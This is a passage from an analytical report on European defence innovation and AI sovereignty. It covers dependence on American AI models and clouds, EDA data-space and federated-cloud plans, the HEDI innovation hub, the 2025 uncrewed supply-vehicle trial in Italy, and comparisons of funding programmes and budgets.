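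The cloud may be easier to replace if the ministry has kept its data in standard formats and avoided tools that only one provider offers. Replacing the model takes more work because two models can respond differently to the same report, so engineers would have to adapt the application, repeat the trials and obtain a new approval. The EDA's white paper on trustworthy AI shows that approval can be difficult even for an update to an existing model. Switching might take days if the ministry already has a second model tested and ready, but it could take many months, perhaps during a war, if the ministry starts looking only after the withdrawal.

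Whether the army has a strategic dependency depends on more than the supplier's nationality. The army can keep using American products and still reduce the risk considerably if it has a local copy, a tested substitute and data it can move. Without them, the system is the kind of dependency that the governments said they would reduce. In the Compass, the governments listed both AI and cloud technologies as critical dependencies but did not say whether Europe should aim for sovereignty in either.

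According to ICDS, the Dutch state secretary for defence wants a substitute for Palantir, the American data-analysis company, that is ready for full use. A British parliamentary report called such dependence on a foreign supplier an "unacceptable point of weakness".

### Plans for European AI in late 2026

In a November brief, ICDS (2026) goes further than the Compass. It argues that European allies must be able to use AI in defence, especially advanced models, without the United States, and that they should build "an entire European AI ecosystem". ICDS is writing about a more European NATO, so it treats sovereignty as a way to strengthen the alliance. It also warns that adoption of military AI is uneven among NATO's European members.

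The brief adds a reason for concern that the Commission and the governments had not considered in 2022. European countries assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would follow the principles for responsible use that the allies were converging on. The second Trump administration has since put speed ahead of many of those principles, partly because of competition with China. A supplier can therefore keep delivering systems that the buyer no longer considers acceptable. Stockpiles and backup contracts offer little protection against this. The buyer would need to be able to inspect and change the system, or have an alternative to it.

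Building an entire European ecosystem would be very expensive, and a cheaper mix of European and foreign products could meet the October brief's standard of control or uninterrupted access. The case for sovereignty seems strongest for models, because their developers can withdraw them quickly and a substitute needs extensive testing. Chips are at least as hard to replace, but an army can keep using the ones it already has.

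The Agency's plans focus on data. It is leading work on a European Defence Artificial Intelligence Data Space, which Digital Watch's *EU plans a secure military data space by 2030* describes as a sovereign military cloud for storage combined with a system for exchanging information between countries. Several European companies have contracts for the early technical work. Member States should begin using the data space in training and joint exercises by 2029, and the Agency expects it to be fully operational in 2030.

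Such a data space would address part of the bottom layer. It could give European developers military data to train their models on, and data was one of the four gaps the Commission identified in 2022. It would not supply a model, so an army could keep its files in a sovereign cloud and still depend on an American company to analyse them. The plan also depends on governments coordinating their future purchases so that their systems remain compatible, which the Agency cannot compel.

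On 17 November 2026, defence ministers meeting as the European Defence Agency's Steering Board approved the year's Coordinated Annual Review on Defence and endorsed "eight collaborative opportunities", according to the Agency's press release. One is a secure, federated cloud for defence. In a federated cloud, each country keeps its own systems and data but follows common rules that let authorised users elsewhere connect. The Agency's chief executive, André Denk, grouped the cloud with space-based early warning and strategic air transport as enablers of European defence, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *EU agrees on eight areas for defence cooperation* (2026). The other five opportunities concern cruise missiles, rocket artillery, ground robots, protection against drones and long-range air defence.

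When ministers endorse an opportunity, they agree that it is worth pursuing together, but governments still have to form a group, write common requirements and find the money. The Agency's total budget for 2027 is €78 million, which would cover little of the cost of a military cloud for 27 countries. It is also unclear how the proposal relates to the data space, which already includes a sovereign cloud and a federated exchange.

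At the same meeting, the ministers endorsed a statement on security of supply. They asked for more predictable investment and wanted industry to take more responsibility for the resilience of its supply chains. For cloud services, that could mean requiring a provider to show that its service would keep running if a foreign government ordered a parent company or supplier to stop supporting it.

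## Defence innovation and the hub inside the Agency

In the Compass, "defence innovation" broadly means getting new ideas, many of them from civilian companies, into military use. It is the work between research and procurement. If a company makes robots that carry goods around warehouses, for example, researchers might look for a way to steer such a robot without satellite signals, and procurement officers might order 500 finished robots with spare parts. Innovation involves finding the company, trying its robot in a muddy field with soldiers, fixing what breaks, and working out which unit would use it and who would repair it.

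Many products fail at this stage, which specialists call the "valley of death". Research grants often end once a prototype works, while ministries usually buy only what their forces have already asked for, so a small company can run out of money while it waits. More companies now face this problem. According to the European Commission's *EU Defence Industry Transformation Roadmap* (2025), more than 230 defence technology start-ups have appeared in Europe since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Private investors put over €5 billion into European defence and security start-ups in 2024, about five times as much as in 2019.

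### How the hub came about

The Hub for EU Defence Innovation (HEDI), the one new body that the governments promised inside the EDA, was already under discussion when they wrote the Compass. In May 2021 the Foreign Affairs Council, where the Member States' ministers meet, called for a stronger EDA role in innovation and told Borrell to present options by the end of the year. One option was a hub inside the Agency, according to the EDA's *Hub for EU Defence Innovation Established within EDA* (2022). The idea was public by January 2022, when Finabel, an organisation through which European armies work on fighting together more easily, published *Innovation in Europe* (2022), a paper on the prospects for such a hub.

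When defence ministers approved the hub on 17 May 2022, Borrell presented this as delivering "one of the Compass' main priorities" in less than two months. That speed was possible because the work had begun ten months before the Compass. The Compass added a deadline and a public commitment to one of the options, which would have made it awkward for ministers to choose another or to wait. The Compass probably secured the decision and may have brought it forward, but the hub could well have opened without it.

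Ministers decided that the Agency's existing staff would run the hub and that, in its first phase, it would make the most of the resources the Agency already had. They also said in their guidelines that the hub should not detract from the Agency's other work. Both conditions seem hard to meet for long without more people or money. Ministers tied the hub to the priorities in the Agency's existing planning tools and asked for yearly reports on its progress.

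### From six activities to four services

*Hub for EU Defence Innovation (HEDI)*, a European Defence Agency factsheet from May 2022, describes the six kinds of activity the hub began with. Staff would build a shared picture of innovation across Europe, award prizes for ideas, set challenges for companies, pay for early demonstrations, hold innovation shows, and help armed forces adopt what worked. The prizes already existed, and the hub was to offer more of them in more fields.

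*HEDI 2.0*, a European Defence Agency brochure from December 2025, divides the hub's history into three phases. In 2022 staff focused on making the hub known and bringing people together. In 2023 and 2024 they made it fully operational and added ways for countries to cooperate. Since 2025 they have been turning it into a European platform for joint design and experimentation, under the name HEDI 2.0. The name and the aim go back to the 2022 factsheet, which left the details for ministers to decide later.

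The brochure also contains an unusually frank finding about the early years, that promising ideas "were not sufficiently connected to real operational use". The Agency does not give the number of ideas that went nowhere, so the size of the problem is unclear. It was also somewhat predictable, since a first phase made up largely of networking and events was more likely to produce contacts than equipment. The Agency responded by paying more attention to what soldiers need, using more flexible ways of buying, and grouping the hub's work into four services:

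- Defence Frontier Insights, in which analysts watch for new technologies and companies, inside and outside the defence sector, and assess their military usefulness;
- the Innovators Forge, which takes companies from an idea to a demonstrator in stages, with more realistic tests at each stage and money for the most promising;
- Uptake of Innovation, which includes field trials and tests against the tactics of a simulated enemy;
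- Strengthening Connections, which covers a network of national innovation bodies that meets three or four times a year, the yearly European Defence Innovation Days, and a pilot training course planned for 2026.

Most of this continues the work planned in 2022. The prizes, challenges and demonstrations seem to have moved into the Forge, and the shows into the last service. The larger change is that staff now start from a military problem and look for companies that might solve it.

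The hub also has instructions newer than the Compass. The Agency's brochure mentions the Compass once, as the hub's origin. It cites several sources for the hub's current direction, namely the Capability Development Plan and the research agenda, the priority areas that EU leaders chose for defence, the 2025 White Paper and the readiness roadmap.

### The 2025 field trial near Rome

The hub's most substantial result so far is a five-week field trial of uncrewed supply vehicles in the summer of 2025. The Italian Army hosted it at a test centre in Montelibretti, near Rome, and at a second site in Nettuno, which the organisers chose for more advanced scenarios. The European Defence Agency's *First EU-level OPEX campaign tests UAV and UGV systems in Italy* (2025) calls it the first "operational experimentation" coordinated at EU level, but acknowledges that individual countries had run similar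 trials before.

The European Defence Agency invited bids in July 2024 and awarded the contracts that December. It chose six companies, one for each class of vehicle:

| Vehicle | Load | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone, cheap enough to lose | Under 10 kg | Beyond Vision (Portugal) |
| Drone with vertical take-off | Up to 50 kg | Altus (Greece) |
| Heavy drone with vertical take-off | Over 50 kg | Schiebel (Austria) |
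| Small ground robot, cheap enough to lose | Under 100 kg | Alisys (Spain) |
| Wheeled ground vehicle | 100 to 1,000 kg | PIAP (Poland) |
| Tracked ground vehicle | 100 to 1,000 kg | ARX Robotics (Germany) |

The vehicles were to bring supplies over the last stretch to troops at the front and, where they were large enough, evacuate the wounded. A seventh contract went to Extensee, a French-led consortium, which had to design the experiment, collect the data, and judge how mature each product was and what an army would have to change to use it, including training, maintenance facilities and doctrine. This assessment is more useful to a ministry than a sales demonstration, because a robot that works well can still be a poor purchase if the unit cannot repair it.

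The Agency brought together a working group of 76 specialists from 14 Member States, Switzerland and Ukraine. Its annual report for 2025 gives a higher figure of 108 experts from 22 countries, which may include everyone who took part over the whole campaign. According to the Agency's short briefing on the results, *Autonomous Systems for Cross-Domain Logistics*, the companies brought 18 vehicles and completed 333 missions in 280 hours of testing. The whole trial cost €1.2 million, very little for an exercise of this kind.

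These figures measure activity, and the briefing has no data on how many loads arrived, how often vehicles broke down or how the systems coped with interference. The European Defence Agency's annual report describes the main result as a "procurement-ready guide" that ministries can use to buy such systems faster.

The trial also mainly tested vehicles and how armies might use them, although the Agency calls them "autonomous systems". The Agency defined the contracts by vehicle type and load weight, and none was for an AI function. The vehicles may well have used AI, since uncrewed vehicles can navigate with it and the Agency wanted the small drones and robots to work in groups, which takes software to coordinate them. But the published results do not separate the software from the machine, so a ministry could not learn from them whose navigation system copes best when an enemy jams satellite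 signals.

That is a significant gap, because software can matter more than the vehicle. The European Commission's November 2025 roadmap cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that AI navigation has raised the hit rate of drones in Ukraine from 10–20% to 70–80%. Such wartime estimates are uncertain, but even a much smaller gain would justify testing the software separately. The hub has done some of this testing indoors, in its projects on AI for wargaming and air defence.

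The Agency has also helped run much larger tests. In September 2025 it helped NATO and the Portuguese Navy run a naval exercise in which 24 nations tested some 300 uncrewed platforms (European Defence Agency, *EDA, NATO enable real-world testing of unmanned systems*, 2025). Participants could try out AI as well as robotics. The exercise was the fifteenth in its series, so Europeans had plenty of experience with such tests before the hub existed.

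### The trials of 2026

The hub planned two trials for 2026. The main one was due in October at Santa Margarida, a Portuguese army training area, and was to cover logistics, loitering munitions and defences against drones, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EDA to test adversarial counter-drone technologies at OPEX 2026*. It was probably connected with ARTEX26, a three-week exercise focused on drones and electronic warfare that Portugal had just hosted, reported in Euronews' *Au Portugal, l’Europe teste ses innovations militaires* (2026).

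Loitering munitions bring the hub closer to the hardest questions about military AI. Five companies reached the field stage of the Sentinel Strike Challenge, a prize contest for such weapons. The European Defence Agency's *EDA names five finalists for loitering munition challenge* (2026) lists technical maturity, operational relevance and safety among the selection criteria. Testers can learn a good deal about a supply robot without looking closely at its software, but for a weapon that looks for its own target, they would also need to know how well it recognises one.

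The other trial was due in Switzerland from 16 to 20 November. The Brussels Times' *Switzerland steps into EU defence trials with focus on unmanned systems* (2026) describes a plan to use drones and ground robots in an urban setting to make deliveries, evacuate the injured and carry out reconnaissance. Switzerland is not an EU member but joined the hub at the end of 2024, and a Swiss expert has worked in the hub's team since April 2026. It is too early to judge either trial.

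### The Commission's programmes and NATO's accelerator

Start-ups can also seek support outside the hub. In the Compass, the governments asked the Commission to develop the EU Defence Innovation Scheme (EUDIS), which it runs as part of the European Defence Fund. In March 2026 the Commission also proposed AGILE, a one-year pilot programme for 2027. NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) helps start-ups adapt their products for defence and gives them access to test centres.

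| Programme | Run by | What it offers companies | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hub | EDA | Prizes, early demonstrations, field trials | €1.2 million for the 2025 trial |
| EUDIS | Commission | Grants, hackathons, business coaching | About €120 million in two groups of calls for 2026 |
| AGILE (proposed) | Commission | Grants of €1–5 million | €115 million for 20–30 projects |
| DIANA | NATO | Accelerator programme, test centres | Companies from across the alliance |

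On paper, the division of labour is fairly clear. The Commission has the money and works mainly with companies, while the Agency has access to defence ministries and can find soldiers for trials. The two have also begun to connect their work. The 42 Defence Fund projects that the Agency manages are mostly innovation projects led by smaller companies and research organisations. According to the Agency, the Commission handed them over partly to bring its scheme and the hub closer together, so that projects can move from research to military use.

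In practice the programmes overlap a good deal. According to Defence Industry Europe's *European Commission approves €1 billion EDF work programme*, the Commission's scheme will support 40 companies through its business accelerator in two eight-month rounds. DIANA offers start-ups similar help. The hub and the Commission both hold contests in which teams build something in a few days. They also both watch for new technologies, the hub through its Frontier Insights service and the Commission through its own research centre, although the Commission has promised to cooperate with the Agency on this.

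Some overlap between programmes is useful, because a company that one jury rejects can try another, and nobody knows in advance which method works best. But each programme has its own forms, deadlines and rules, and a company with ten employees may spend months on applications. Ministries also have to send experts to every programme.

AI appears more explicitly in the Commission's programmes than in the hub's trials. For 2026, the European Commission (2025) announced a contest to improve AI for "tactical situational awareness", or soldiers' understanding of what is happening around them. AGILE is also open to AI companies. Heinz reports in *Can AGILE boost the EU’s defence readiness?* that applicants would learn within four months whether they had won funding, and that forces should be using the results within three years. AGILE comes close to what the hub is trying to do, but with far more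 money. In June 2026 the EEAS expected negotiations on AGILE to finish by the end of the year.

The Agency and the Commission also work with Ukraine on BraveTech EU, a programme that began in July 2025 and has up to €100 million available, half of it from the EU's defence programmes. It may be the best chance of fixing the hub's early weakness, since Ukrainian units can report within days whether a product works in combat.

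### The money behind the ambition

The Agency's budget for 2027 is €78 million, less than the proposed budget for AGILE alone. The Agency's budget is 8.7% higher than in 2026, according to Nordic Defence Sector. This budget understates the work the Agency organises, because governments pay for most projects separately. In 2025 the Agency ran 87 such projects on research and military equipment, worth €558 million, according to the European Defence Agency (2026).

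National spending is far larger. EU governments spent €13 billion on defence research and development in 2024, and the Agency expected the total to reach €17 billion in 2025. The United States spent €138 billion in 2024, Heinz reports, while estimates for China come to €38 billion. According to the Agency, research and development makes up about 4% of defence spending in the EU and 16% in the United States. The American category also includes testing and evaluation, so the two figures may not be exactly comparable, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

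Most of the new defence money since the invasion of Ukraine has gone to areas other than research and development. Lappas (2025), in *Adapting not emulating*, a paper on what Europe could learn from American defence innovation, calculated that EU research and development spending had grown by 37% since 2022, while equipment spending had grown by 81%. Governments had good reason to put equipment first, because their stocks were low after deliveries to Ukraine and there was a war nearby. The jump in research and development spending that the Agency expected for 2025 would narrow the gap somewhat if equipment spending grew more slowly that year.

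Joint research is growing faster, though from a low base. The Agency expects European countries to spend more than €600 million on it in 2026, up from €359 million in 2023. At the end of 2025 it was negotiating 82 new research projects worth €490 million, considerably more than the 52 already running were worth.

In May 2026 defence ministers agreed to strengthen the Agency in three steps over three years. According to the European Defence Agency, the plan covers research and innovation, joint procurement, capability development, policy support and the Agency's own organisation. So far ministers have endorsed only the first step, which was due to begin in mid-2026. It provides for more field trials and a new centre for joint purchases of services and off-the-shelf equipment. Denk said the Agency would move some existing staff to these tasks and start recruiting in June.

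The purchasing centre could matter more to the hub than extra trials would. If several countries like a robot they have seen in a trial, the Agency could buy it for them, which would give companies a route from trial to sale. The Agency justifies the plan with requests from EU leaders in October 2025 and March 2026 and with its own 2024 long-term review, but does not cite the Compass.

### Incremental or transformative?

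Soon after ministers adopted the Compass, the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, called its planned changes to defence innovation "incremental rather than transformative" in *Defence innovation and the European Union’s Strategic Compass* (2022). The institute took this as a sign that Europe still lacked a strong political consensus for innovating faster.

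The hub's record largely supports the first part of that judgement. Ministers built the hub from existing staff and activities, and its first trial cost less than a fiftieth of the Agency's annual budget. The innovation pages of the June 2026 progress report support the same conclusion. There the EEAS lists the trial, the Innovation Days, the launch of HEDI 2.0, two Commission hackathons that drew more than 800 participants, and an EU office in Kyiv that connects European start-ups with Ukrainian industry and forces. It names no product that an army has adopted as a result. Four years is a short time in defence development, but the hub exists for short-term innovation, and the Commission notes that Ukrainian companies have delivered drones and software in weeks.

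The point about political consensus is less accurate now. Governments are spending much more on research and development than in 2022, and their ministers want a stronger Agency. But the war and the later readiness plans explain most of this shift, and the ministers' caution about the second and third steps suggests that the consensus is limited.

Starting small also had some merit, because a hub with a large budget in 2022 might have spent it on the kind of ideas that, by the Agency's own account, had too little connection to military use. The delay in field experiments is harder to defend. The Agency's May 2022 plans for the hub already included them, but the first took place three years later.
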